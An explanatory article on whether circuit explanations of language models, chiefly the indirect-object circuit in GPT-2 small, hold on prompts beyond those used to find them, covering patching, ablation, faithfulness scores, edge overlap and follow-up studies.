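# Do circuit explanations of language models hold beyond the prompts they were tested on?

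## Circuits, ablation and the indirect-object example

A circuit explanation describes how a language model produces one behavior in terms of the model's internal parts. It identifies a circuit, which is a subset of the model's components and the connections between them, and describes what each part does and what procedure the whole carries out. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained neural networks, have proposed such explanations for how models pick the right name to finish a sentence, add numbers, continue repeated text and recall facts.

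Circuit studies usually start from prompts built for the purpose. A researcher writes a template, a sentence with slots, and fills the slots with names, numbers or objects to get hundreds or thousands of prompts. The researcher then finds and checks the circuit on these discovery prompts. People who use language models type other things, so it matters whether an explanation that fits the discovery prompts also fits prompts with a different template, phrasing, number range, language or domain.

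Most of the evidence on this question comes from small and mid-sized open models. The most studied circuit is in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 117 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than current commercial systems have. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing circuit-finding methods, caution that a model this small may rely on qualitatively different mechanisms from larger models trained on more data.

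### Inside a language model

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the surname "Dursley", which splits into "D", "urs" and "ley". The model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token, and a final step converts the logits into probabilities.

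The model keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for every token position. The vector starts as a representation of the token, and each layer in turn adds its result to the vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Every component reads from it and writes back into it, so the input to a late component is the sum of what all the earlier ones wrote.

Attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons, also called feed-forward sublayers) write to the vector at each position. An attention head gives each earlier position a weight and copies information from those positions in proportion to the weights. It uses three learned transformations to compute a query at the current position and a key and a value at each earlier position. The better a key matches the query, the larger the weight, and the value determines what content the head copies. A head "attends to" a token when it gives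 that token a large weight. An MLP works on each position separately, so only attention heads move information from one position to another. Each neuron in an MLP takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries, passes it through a nonlinear function and writes the result back.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Researchers label a head by layer and number, counting from zero, so head 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer. Connections between components are called edges, and Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 of them in this model.

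### Patching and ablation

To learn which of these parts matter for a behavior, researchers run the model, overwrite the output of one component (its activation) and observe what happens to the prediction.

Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from a run on a different prompt. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, illustrates this with "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt, which produces "Paris", and saves the activations. The experimenter then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, which produces "Rome". Finally, the experimenter repeats the Colosseum run with one activation swapped for its saved Eiffel Tower value. If the answer moves toward "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks.

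The second prompt determines what such an experiment can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in". Replacing it with its Italian translation would locate where the model stores the language of the prompt, while replacing it with "The Louvre is in" would locate where the model handles the landmark. The experiment cannot detect anything that both prompts share. With "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", patching finds the components that respond to the person but misses any that merely make the answer a country.

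The direction of copying also matters. The clean prompt shows the behavior, and the corrupted prompt is an altered version of it. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behavior, while copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the original was necessary. If two heads can each produce the behavior alone, breaking only one changes nothing, so a search for necessary parts will miss both. GPT-2 small contains heads of roughly this sort.

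Ablation means replacing a component's activation to see what the component contributed. The replacement can be zero, an average over many prompts, or the value from another prompt. Zero is the simplest choice but somewhat arbitrary, since later components may depend on the signal's usual average level. Replacing an activation with its average removes only what varies across the averaged prompts and keeps what they have in common.

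Patching a head changes the input of every component after it, so it is hard to tell whether the head affects the output directly or through other heads. Path patching isolates one route. The experimenter runs the model on the original prompt and on an altered one, then reruns the original with the sending head set to its altered value and all other heads frozen at their original values. This gives the input that a chosen receiving component would get if only the sender's direct contribution to it had changed. In a final run, the experimenter gives the receiver that input and lets everything after it respond normally. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the technique, and *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended it to hypotheses about any number of paths.

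Doing all this by hand is slow, so several groups have automated it. The ACDC algorithm, from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), runs a separate experiment on each of the model's edges and deletes the edge if performance stays within a set tolerance without it. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), the method of Hanna and colleagues, estimates every edge's patching effect at once, using gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as an activation changes. It averages the gradients over several blends of the corrupted and clean prompts, because the gradient at the clean prompt alone can be close to zero even for an edge that matters. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit of these methods, lists EAP-IG as its recommended default.

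*Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) describes the usual workflow for such methods. The researcher scores each edge on each prompt, averages the scores over the dataset, and keeps the smallest set of top-ranked edges that preserves enough of the model's behavior, generally 80% or more.

### The faithfulness score

"Preserves enough of the behavior" needs a number, and the usual one is faithfulness. The experimenter ablates everything outside the circuit and checks how much of the full model's performance survives. Performance usually means the logit difference: the logit of the correct next token minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. Mueller and colleagues define the score as

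faithfulness = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(G) − m(empty))

Here m is the logit difference averaged over the prompts, C is the circuit running alone, G is the full model, and "empty" is the model with every component ablated.

Suppose the full model favors the right token by 3.0 and the circuit alone favors it by 2.0. With everything ablated, the model favors the wrong token by 1.0, so m(empty) is −1.0. The gap between the empty circuit and the full model is 3.0 − (−1.0) = 4.0, and the circuit recovers 2.0 − (−1.0) = 3.0 of it. Its faithfulness is 3/4, or 0.75.

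A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model on this measure, and 0 means that it does no better than the empty circuit. The score can exceed 1 if the circuit outperforms the model, or fall below 0 if it does worse than the empty circuit. Some papers skip the baseline and divide the circuit's logit difference by the model's, which gives 2/3 in the same example. Scores from different papers are therefore not always comparable, and Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that even small changes in the ablation procedure can change the scores substantially.

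### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

The best-known circuit explanation concerns a task that Wang and colleagues call indirect object identification. A sentence introduces two people, then mentions one of them (the subject) again as the giver, and the model should complete it with the other (the indirect object). For example, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

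They wrote 15 templates and filled them with 100 English first names and short hand-made lists of places and objects, all single tokens. In 13 templates one person gives the other something, and in the other two the pair argue and then one speaks to the other. Each template comes in two name orders. If A is the indirect object and B the subject, the example above is ABBA (Mary, John, John, then Mary as the answer). Swapping the first two names gives BABA: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small preferred the indirect object to the subject 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

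The ablation used averages over the same templates filled with three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Kate gave a drink to". These sentences keep the grammar and the expectation that a name comes next, but no name repeats, so nothing marks one of the earlier names as the answer. The circuit therefore explains how the model chooses between two names, but not how it comes to predict a name at all.

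Wang and colleagues searched backward from the output. Path patching from every head to the final logits identified three heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) that pushed strongly toward the right answer and two (10.7 and 11.10) that pushed against it. At the last position, the three helpful heads, which the researchers called name movers, put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. To test whether these heads simply copy whatever they attend to, the researchers fed them other names and checked whether the name appeared among the top five predicted tokens. It did more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

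The next step was to find out why these heads attend to Mary and not to John. Path patching into their queries led to four heads in layers 7 and 8, and path patching into the values of those four led to heads in earlier layers that respond to a repeated name. Wang and colleagues ended up with 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the subject's first mention onto the token after it |
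| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the subject's second mention, attend to the first and signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Produce the same signal by another route, through the token that followed the first mention |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers' attention away from the subject |
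| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their scores |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little until the name movers are gone, then do much of their work |

The procedure behind the table has three steps: find all the names that have appeared so far (Mary, John, John), drop the one that repeats (John), and output the one that is left (Mary).

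Wang and colleagues also found that the S-inhibition heads pass on two signals, the identity of the repeated name and the position of its first mention. They varied each signal separately by patching in activations from sentences where one was reversed or scrambled. Reversing both took the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now preferred John. The position signal had more than twice the effect of the identity signal. It seemed to encode the distance between the two mentions of the name, since longer openings to the sentence made no difference.

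Wang and colleagues were surprised to find backup name movers. When they ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads began doing the same job. They suspected that the backups resulted from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them, but they did not test this.

The account leaves out the MLPs, because the study intervened only on attention heads and left every MLP running. Knocking out any one MLP did little harm, except in the first layer, but knocking out all the MLPs after the first layer left the model unable to do the task.

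### The study's own checks

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit against three criteria, which later work has used in various forms. To test faithfulness, they compared the circuit's average logit difference with the model's. The model's average was 3.56, and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, or 87% of the model's.

A circuit can be faithful and still omit parts of the model's mechanism. A cut-down circuit, without the negative and backup name movers and a few other heads, came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the full circuit of 26 heads did. The researchers therefore also tested completeness, which requires the circuit and the model to perform similarly when the same heads are removed from both. If the model has a backup mechanism that the circuit lacks, removing the heads it backs up will break the circuit but not the model. The cut-down circuit failed this test under random removals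 and under removal of whole classes of heads, and the full circuit passed. But a greedy search, which picked heads one by one to maximize the mismatch, found sets whose removal left the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart, nearly the size of the original effect. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not say what they had in common. The full circuit did about as badly on this test as the cut-down one.

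The third criterion, minimality, requires that the circuit contain no unnecessary heads. For each head, the researchers looked for a set of other heads to remove first, so that also removing this head would noticeably change the logit difference. Every head passed, though removing the weakest changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

All three checks used prompts from the same 15 templates on which the researchers had found the circuit, with only the names and objects varied. Wang and colleagues also ran two tests on other kinds of text. In the first, they ran GPT-2 small on random tokens repeated twice and confirmed that several of the early heads behave there as labeled. This supports the description of those heads but doesn't test the whole circuit. In the second, they wrote passages in which both names repeat, by inserting a short sentence such as "Mary had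 a good day" between the opening, which introduces John and Mary, and the part where John hands something over. The three-step procedure fails on these passages because it removes every repeated name, which leaves none to choose. The model's logit difference fell to 1.23, and it gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time. Adding a third mention of John instead did not hurt performance, so the extra sentence itself did not cause the drop.

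That experiment ran the full model, not the circuit. It shows that knowing the circuit can help a researcher guess where the model will make mistakes, although the authors concede that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit. The model still got most of them right, which remains to be explained. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, later ran the circuit itself on prompts of this kind.

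"Find the names, drop the repeated one, output the other" reads as a rule for any sentence with two people in it, and much of its appeal comes from that generality. The evidence for it is narrower. Heimersheim and Nanda write that patching results don't show how a model behaves outside the prompts used. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues go further and treat the dataset as part of the definition of the behavior. They write that an explanation that is accurate on one dataset may transfer to another, but in general does not. Rai and colleagues add that the standard workflow assumes, without checking, that the model handles every prompt in the dataset in the same way. It is therefore unclear whether the indirect-object explanation applies only to the fifteen sentence frames used to test it or to any sentence in which one of two names is repeated.

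## What it means for an explanation to hold on new prompts

Suppose a researcher has found the indirect-object circuit on prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and then tries "Mary met John for lunch, and afterwards John handed the bill to". The researcher could check five things, and a claim that the explanation generalizes could rest on any one of them.

| Claim | What has to be true on the new prompts |
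|---|---|
| Behavior | The model still does the task |
| Transfer | The circuit found on the discovery prompts is still faithful |
| Overlap | A fresh search finds the same components or edges |
| Roles | The components receive the same signals and do the same jobs |
| Algorithm | The stated procedure still predicts what the model outputs |

Each claim can be true while its neighbor in the table is false, and the other way round.

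### Early evidence that explanations depend on the dataset

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined individual neurons in the final layer of BERT, an earlier language model from Google. They used a common method, which is to run many sentences through the model, pick the ones that activate a neuron most strongly, and look for what those sentences have in common. Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, its top sentences described historical events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, the top ones described characters taking something out of a pocket or briefcase.

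Neuron 221 was not unusual. Pairs of annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set held the ten that most activated a neuron or ten chosen at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets and 14% of the random ones. Across four text collections, the average neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns. Random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons, produced patterns about as often as single neurons (82%), so a clear pattern is weak evidence that a neuron represents anything in particular.

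Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed the effect mainly to the geometry of BERT's representation space. BERT places similar sentences close together, and each text collection occupies its own region of the space. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbors with a shared topic, and the topic changes with the collection. Some directions did have the same meaning across collections. For 1.9% of the neuron-word pairs tested, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose in all four collections. Within any single collection, 23% to 30% of pairs showed such a trend. They advised other researchers to test their interpretations on several datasets.

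Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested something closer to a circuit. Researchers often simplify part of a model before interpreting it, so Friedman's team checked whether the simplified version still matched the original on new inputs. They trained two-layer models on strings of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and nesting up to ten deep, and scored them on predicting the right closing bracket. The models learned something close to a known algorithm, in which the first layer works out the nesting depth and the second attends to the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

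The researchers then compressed the second layer's queries and keys to the few dimensions that captured most of the variation across 1,000 training sequences. With only four dimensions, the compressed model matched the original nearly 100% of the time on bracket patterns seen in training. On unseen patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the compressed model's outputs differed considerably from the original's.

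They found a similar gap in four-layer models trained on Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was largest when they compressed an attention head that helps repeat words from earlier in the code. The compressed model agreed with the original 75% of the time on Java and as little as 61% on the other languages. The gap was smaller for spaces and keywords, which a model can often predict from nearby text, and there was no gap on Java code with deeper nesting. One explanation they offer is that compression keeps the features that vary most and drops weaker ones, which may matter little on familiar inputs but a great deal on new ones.

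The models were small, and the team simplified only one component at a time. But a circuit is also a simplification fitted to a dataset, in this case the prompts used to find it.

### Behavior and transfer

In the bracket experiment, the behavior holds but the simplified account of it doesn't. The same thing happens to a circuit whenever new prompts require components that the discovery prompts did not.

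A circuit can also transfer perfectly to prompts on which the model fails the task, because faithfulness compares the circuit with the model and ignores the right answer. If the full model favors the wrong name by 2.0 on the new prompts, and the circuit alone also favors it by 2.0, the circuit's faithfulness is 1. That would be a good result for the explanation, since the circuit would account for the model's mistakes as well as its successes.

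Sometimes a model does so poorly on new prompts that there is too little behavior left to explain. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained models of about 416 million parameters to predict the next step in short logical proofs written in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. With the best training regime, the models got 95.79% of new examples from the training generator right. Accuracy fell to 2.92% when the goal came before the premises, 1.30% with relabeled prompts, 0.51% when the irrelevant premises were changed and 0.42% on more deeply nested proofs. Sheng and Fu therefore limit their circuit findings to the original family of prompts. Checking a model's accuracy takes far less work than searching for a circuit, so it makes sense to do it first.

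### Transfer and edge overlap

To test for overlap, the researcher repeats the search on the new prompts and compares the two circuits. Edge overlap, also called the Jaccard index or intersection over union, is the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number that appear in either one. If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 60, they contain 140 distinct edges in total, and the overlap is 60/140, or about 0.43. This is lower than the 60% of edges that each circuit shares with the other because the denominator includes the unshared edges of both.

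Size differences also lower the score. If a 100-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 200-edge circuit, the overlap is only 100/200 = 0.5. The score also means little unless it is compared with chance. Two random sets of 100 edges from GPT-2 small's 32,491 would share about 0.3 edges on average, so 60 shared edges between two 100-edge circuits would be strong evidence of a connection, even though the overlap would be only 0.43.

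Two circuits can share few edges and both perform well on the same prompts. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for a circuit that solves the indirect-object task, then searched for another with a penalty for reusing edges from the first. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each chose the right name on 100% of prompts with every other edge set to zero, yet they shared only 96 of the 2,351 edges that appear in either, an overlap of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46 edges, an overlap of about 2%.

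Both circuits came from the same task, so the wording of the prompts can't explain the difference. Low overlap between a circuit found on old prompts and one found on new prompts is therefore weak evidence that the model has switched mechanisms. The experiment shows that such pairs exist, but the penalty pushed the two circuits apart, so ordinary repeated searches might not produce them.

High overlap doesn't guarantee transfer either. Hanna and colleagues took the smallest circuit that reached 85% faithfulness on each of nine tasks in GPT-2 small and ran it on the other eight. In one task, the model names the country for a given capital, and in another it names a category, such as "gems" after "diamonds, and other". The circuits for these two tasks had a node overlap of 0.58 (the same ratio, computed on heads and MLPs instead of edges). The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61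 on capitals, relative to the capital task's own circuit, while the capital circuit reached only 0.2 on categories. Overlap can't show this difference because it is the same in both directions. The category circuit was much larger, which probably helped it on other tasks.

Across all pairs of tasks, node overlap had a correlation of 0.86 with cross-task faithfulness. Overlap predicts faithfulness well when it is near 0 or 1 but poorly in between, partly because some edges matter more than others. The edge from the input to the first MLP is often essential, and a circuit without it can fail even if it has nearly everything else.

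### Components, roles and the stated algorithm

Two circuits can contain the same heads while those heads respond to different information. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, define a signal as the specific part of an earlier component's output that makes a head attend to a particular token. Removing the signals identified for a head lowers its attention to that token below a set threshold. On indirect-object prompts, they found that some heads receive systematically different signals depending on the prompt's format. On prompts in four languages, they found that the model reuses components but that the signals are often specific to a language. In such cases the circuits overlap, but the claim that their shared heads play the same roles fails, at least in part. The test examines why a head attends to a token, so it doesn't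 show whether the head also copies different content.

Different components can also fill the same role, as the backup name movers do. Sheng and Fu found that two separately trained models used different specific components for one type of proof, though their circuits followed the same rough path. In both, attention heads pick out the relevant earlier tokens and later MLPs raise the score of the right answer.

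Even when every component keeps its role, the stated algorithm can give the wrong prediction. When Friedman's team tested their bracket models on strings nested more deeply than any in training, accuracy fell to about 75%. They then forced the second layer to put all its attention on the highest-scoring token, as the description "attend to the most recent unmatched bracket" implies. The altered model did slightly better than the original. The original often attended most to the correct bracket but still answered wrongly because too much of its attention went to other tokens, so the simple description would have predicted success on strings where the model failed.

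The indirect-object rule has a similar limit because it covers only the choice between two names. If a new prompt makes "the" or "his" the most likely next word, every head in the circuit could work as usual, raising "Mary" above "John", and the rule would still predict the wrong output.

Conversely, a rule can predict a model's outputs correctly even when the model computes them in a different way. Correct predictions show only that the rule and the model produce the same outputs on the inputs tested.

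### Heads, edges or signals

Whether two circuits match can depend on the level of detail at which a researcher compares them. Suppose a model has two early heads, A and B, and two later heads, C and D. On one set of prompts, A sends information to C and B sends it to D. On another set, A sends to D and B to C. The two circuits share all four heads but no edges, so their node overlap is 1 and their edge overlap is 0. Even identical edges can carry different signals. A new prompt could shift the balance between the S-inhibition heads' identity and position signals without adding or removing any edge.

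Hanna and colleagues found a node overlap of at least 0.25 between any two of their nine tasks, while edge overlap was often between 0.05 and 0.15. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of models that grade text, also found that node overlap was well above edge overlap for every pair of tasks. Some of that difference would arise by chance. GPT-2 small has 156 heads and MLPs, so two random selections of 60 would overlap by about 0.24, while two random selections of 1,000 edges would overlap by less than 0.02.

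The right level of detail for judging whether an explanation holds on new prompts depends on the purpose. Every explanation generalizes at the coarsest level, because all behaviors use the same model, and none generalizes at the finest, because no two prompts produce exactly the same activations. A researcher who wants to disable a behavior by ablating a few heads may only need to know that the same heads matter on the new prompts. Predicting which prompts will cause errors probably requires knowing what signals those heads carry.

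Sheng and Fu compared circuits from an ordinary version of their model with circuits from a version trained with 75% of its weights held at zero. For each circuit, they counted the connections running through each attention head and listed the ten heads with the most. On proofs that both models solved, the lists had an average overlap score of 0.666, or about eight shared heads out of ten. This looks like good evidence that the two models use similar circuits.

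But many heads had the same count, and the ranking broke ties by head number, which favors the same heads in both lists. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, leaving the circuits and scores unchanged, the overlap fell to 0.028, or about half a head in common. Comparing groups of connections instead of heads gave an overlap of 0.163, against 0.155 for random draws weighted by the same scores. A separate method, which scored individual weights and produced no ties, gave a head overlap of 0.00585, against 0.00534 by chance.

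High overlap scores can also mislead, because random sets can score almost as high. Extracting circuits twice from the same model gave an overlap of 0.78 to 0.80 between connection groups, but for the model with mostly zero weights, random sets of the same size scored 0.75 to 0.77.

The proofs are synthetic, and Sheng and Fu compare two models on one family of prompts, whereas testing an explanation on new prompts means comparing one model on two families. The problem carries over because the ranking and counting work the same way in both cases. Sheng and Fu ask researchers to report which kind of circuit they extracted and by what rule, how they broke ties, how a random baseline scores, and whether the claim concerns heads, connections or something else.

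They also tested proofs that combine several logical steps, keeping only the circuits for the individual steps involved and ablating the rest. In the ordinary model, this preserved 93% of the correct predictions. Keeping the circuits for a poorly matched set of steps preserved 77%, and keeping random sets of components of the same size preserved 30%. Much of the circuits' success therefore seems to come from something common to all the proofs, perhaps their shared format. A circuit that preserves 77% of correct predictions on a new task may have little to do with what is specific to that task.

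### Two thought experiments

A model could solve the indirect-object task in two ways, using mechanism A when the prompt begins with "When" and mechanism B otherwise. The two mechanisms have 100 edges each and share none, but both find the repeated name and output the other one. A researcher might discover A on prompts that all begin with "When", then test it on prompts that begin with "After", where the model uses B.

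Suppose a model still does the task on new prompts, but uses circuit B instead of circuit A, the one found on the original prompts. Circuit A is no longer faithful, because the test ablates everything outside A, including B. A new circuit search finds B, which shares no edges with A, and the heads in A no longer have their old roles. Yet the stated algorithm still predicts every answer. A researcher who tested the algorithm could report that the explanation generalizes perfectly, while one who tested the circuit could report that it fails completely, and both would have measured correctly.

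Mixing the prompts doesn't necessarily help. If nine in ten begin with "When", and the model favors the right name equally strongly on every prompt, circuit A has an average faithfulness of about 0.9. This passes the usual 80% cutoff, although the circuit contributes nothing on the remaining tenth. If the split is even, the search has to keep both mechanisms, so it returns a 200-edge circuit that is faithful on both kinds of prompt, though any given prompt uses only half of it.

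The researcher might also miss the component that reads the first word and chooses the mechanism. If the corrupted prompts change only the names, they begin with the same word as the clean ones, so activation patching won't reveal that component. The circuit would then leave out the most important fact about how the model behaves on new prompts. A researcher who learned of the switch could give a true explanation by including it or by covering only prompts that begin with "When".

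In the second thought experiment, two models add pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99. One works column by column and carries the one, while the other stores all 10,000 answers in a table. A researcher who tests every pair finds that the explanation "it adds the two numbers" predicts both models' answers perfectly. On 100 + 7, the first model gives 107, but the second has no entry in its table.

The two models are equally accurate on the tested pairs, but a researcher can tell them apart by intervening on their parts. Ablating the adder's step that carries from the units column would break the 4,500 of 10,000 sums whose last digits add up to ten or more, while ablating one entry in the table would break one sum. The researcher could then conclude that the adder has a general procedure, which is some reason to expect it to work beyond 99 before trying it. The difference doesn't affect the models'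 answers as long as nobody asks them to add numbers above 99.

The line between the two isn't sharp. The adder could itself store a table of the 100 one-digit sums and look up each column in it. It would still work on longer numbers if it applied the same table and carrying step to every column.

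## Indirect-object identification on prompts the original study did not use

Like the addition table, the three-step rule for indirect objects has no answer for some inputs, because when both names repeat, no name is left to output. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still gets most such sentences right, but they tested only the full model on them. Nainani and colleagues also ran the circuit on them, then used the new prompts to search for a circuit again.

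### Prompts that repeat the right name

Nainani and colleagues built two variants of the task, DoubleIO and TripleIO ("IO" stands for indirect object). For the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", DoubleIO adds "Mary was happy" after the opening clause, so both names appear twice. TripleIO also adds "Mary sat on a bench", so Mary appears three times and John twice. The correct answer is "Mary" in all three versions.

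They generated 200 prompts of each kind from templates modeled on the original fifteen. Read literally, the rule gives no answer to either variant. Nainani and colleagues also consider a looser reading, in which the circuit suppresses the name that repeats most often. On TripleIO prompts that reading predicts "John". On neither reading should the circuit favor "Mary", but it does:

| Measure | Original prompts | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
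|---|---|---|---|
| Full model's logit difference | 3.484 | 2.118 | 1.227 |
| Old circuit's logit difference | 3.119 | 2.722 | 3.174 |
| Old circuit's faithfulness | 0.895 | 1.285 | 2.586 |

Faithfulness here is the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's, with no baseline subtracted. GPT-2 small still favors the right name, but its logit difference falls by 1.37 after the first extra mention of Mary and by another 0.89 after the second. The circuit's logit difference stays near 3. The old circuit doesn't transfer because it does the task better than the model does. On TripleIO prompts, it favors "Mary" more than two and a half times as strongly as the model.

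The paper says that GPT-2 small prefers the right name on DoubleIO prompts about 89% of the time. This figure comes from converting the average logit difference, 2.118, into a probability. If the two names were the only options, that difference would give the right one a probability of 1/(1 + e^−2.118), or about 0.89. But the average difference doesn't determine how often the model prefers the right name. If the difference were 5 on half the prompts and −0.8 on the other half, the average would still be about 2.1, and the model would prefer the wrong name half the time.

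The two measures also disagree on the original prompts. Wang and colleagues' average difference of 3.56 converts to a 97% probability of the right name over the other name, but the model preferred the right name on 99.3% of their prompts. The average probability of that name was only 49%, because the model also gives probability to other words. On their own sentences with an extra mention of the right name, the average difference was 1.23, well below 2.118, so the size of the drop seems to depend on how the extra mention is worded or where it goes.

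### S2 hacking

The circuit's attention patterns gave the first clue to why it scored so highly. Nainani and colleagues measured how much each head attends to its usual token on the original prompts and on the variants. Most heads changed by less than 0.05 in the circuit, but several changed more in the full model, especially the name movers. The extra sentences affected the full model, but their effect didn't reach most of the circuit.

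The reason is that researchers run a circuit on its own by replacing the output of everything outside it with an average. The indirect-object circuit includes heads only at particular token positions. It includes the duplicate-token heads, for example, only at the subject's second mention, because no other name repeats in the original prompts. Running the circuit on its own therefore also averages away what those heads write at other positions.

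On a DoubleIO prompt, the duplicate-token heads in the full model respond at both the second "John" and the second "Mary", and send both signals toward the S-inhibition heads. In the circuit, the ablation removes the signal from the second "Mary". The S-inhibition heads then receive evidence against John only, so they turn the name movers away from John, and the circuit predicts "Mary" by a wide margin. To decide which positions to keep, the experimenter has to label one of the names as the subject, and because the subject is always the wrong answer, the choice of positions already gives away the right one.

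Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking, after S2, the label for the subject's second mention. It is a side effect of the test and doesn't happen in the full model. It also can't appear on the original prompts, because only one name repeats and the ablated positions hold no competing signal.

They traced the effect through the circuit on a sample of 50 prompts. Duplicate-token head 3.0 treats the two repeated names about equally in the full model but favors John's repeat in the circuit. Induction heads 5.5 and 5.9 show the same shift. S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but in the circuit it attends to "John" more than twice as much.

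Other heads favor John's repeat even in the full model, including S-inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.10 and induction head 6.9. These heads probably explain why GPT-2 small still leans toward the right answer, but it is less clear why they favor John. John is the last person mentioned in every template, so the rule "output the name that did not come last" would also give "Mary" on every prompt. GPT-2 small can't be following only that rule, because extra mentions of Mary hurt its performance, but these templates can't show how much John's position contributes.

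### Rebuilding the circuit

To find out how the full model handles the variants, Nainani and colleagues started with the original circuit and restored the paths that the ablation had cut, trying different input tokens as starting points. For DoubleIO prompts, restoring the paths that start at Mary's second mention matched the full model best. This added ten edges, two for each of the three duplicate-token heads and two previous-token heads. Restoring the paths from Mary's first mention changed little, and restoring paths from other tokens made the match worse. TripleIO prompts needed the same ten edges and ten more for Mary's third mention.

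| Circuit | Heads | Edges | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness | Edge overlap with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26 | 110 | 3.119 | 0.90 | 1 |
| DoubleIO | 26 | 120 | 1.621 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| TripleIO | 26 | 130 | 0.974 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

(The paper gives TripleIO faithfulness as 0.778 in one place and 0.79 in another. The logit differences work out to 0.79.)

The new edges make the circuit worse at the task but make it match the model more closely. They carry the signal that Mary's name has repeated, and the S-inhibition heads respond by steering the name movers away from Mary as well as John. This explains why GPT-2 small becomes less sure of the answer as mentions of Mary increase, which the old circuit couldn't explain.

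Nainani and colleagues conclude that the model reuses the entire circuit and adds a few inputs. The overlap figures support this less than they seem to. Because they started from the old circuit and only added to it, all 110 old edges were bound to appear in the new circuits, and the overlap had to be 110/120 and 110/130. This method can't reveal whether some of the old parts no longer matter.

A second search gives better evidence. Nainani and colleagues used path patching, as in the original study, to measure the direct effect of every attention head on the final logits, and then worked backward to the name movers' queries and the S-inhibition heads' values. At each stage, the heads with large effects were already in the circuit. If GPT-2 small used a different set of heads when both names repeat, this search would have had a fair chance of finding them. It also confirmed the direction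 of the new edges. The heads that help when the signal comes from the second "John" have a large effect in the opposite direction when it comes from the second "Mary".

This makes the reuse claim credible for the main heads but less secure for all 26. The researchers don't report the completeness and minimality tests that Wang and colleagues ran, so some heads could be unnecessary on the new prompts. The search also left out the MLPs, as the original one did. Both rebuilt circuits account for slightly less than 80% of the model's preference for the right name, which is the usual cutoff.

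A head that appears in two circuits might do something different in each. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, inspected all 144 heads in GPT-2 small and estimated that about 90% of them do at least two unrelated things. Head 10.2, one of the backup name movers, also helps copy digits (as in "Image 2/8 ... Image 5/8") and complete web addresses. When they ablated each head in layer 10, removing 10.2 hurt both tasks the most. So when a head appears in a circuit, its role there has to be checked separately. Nainani and colleagues checked this by comparing attention patterns, which show where a head attends but don't fully explain why.

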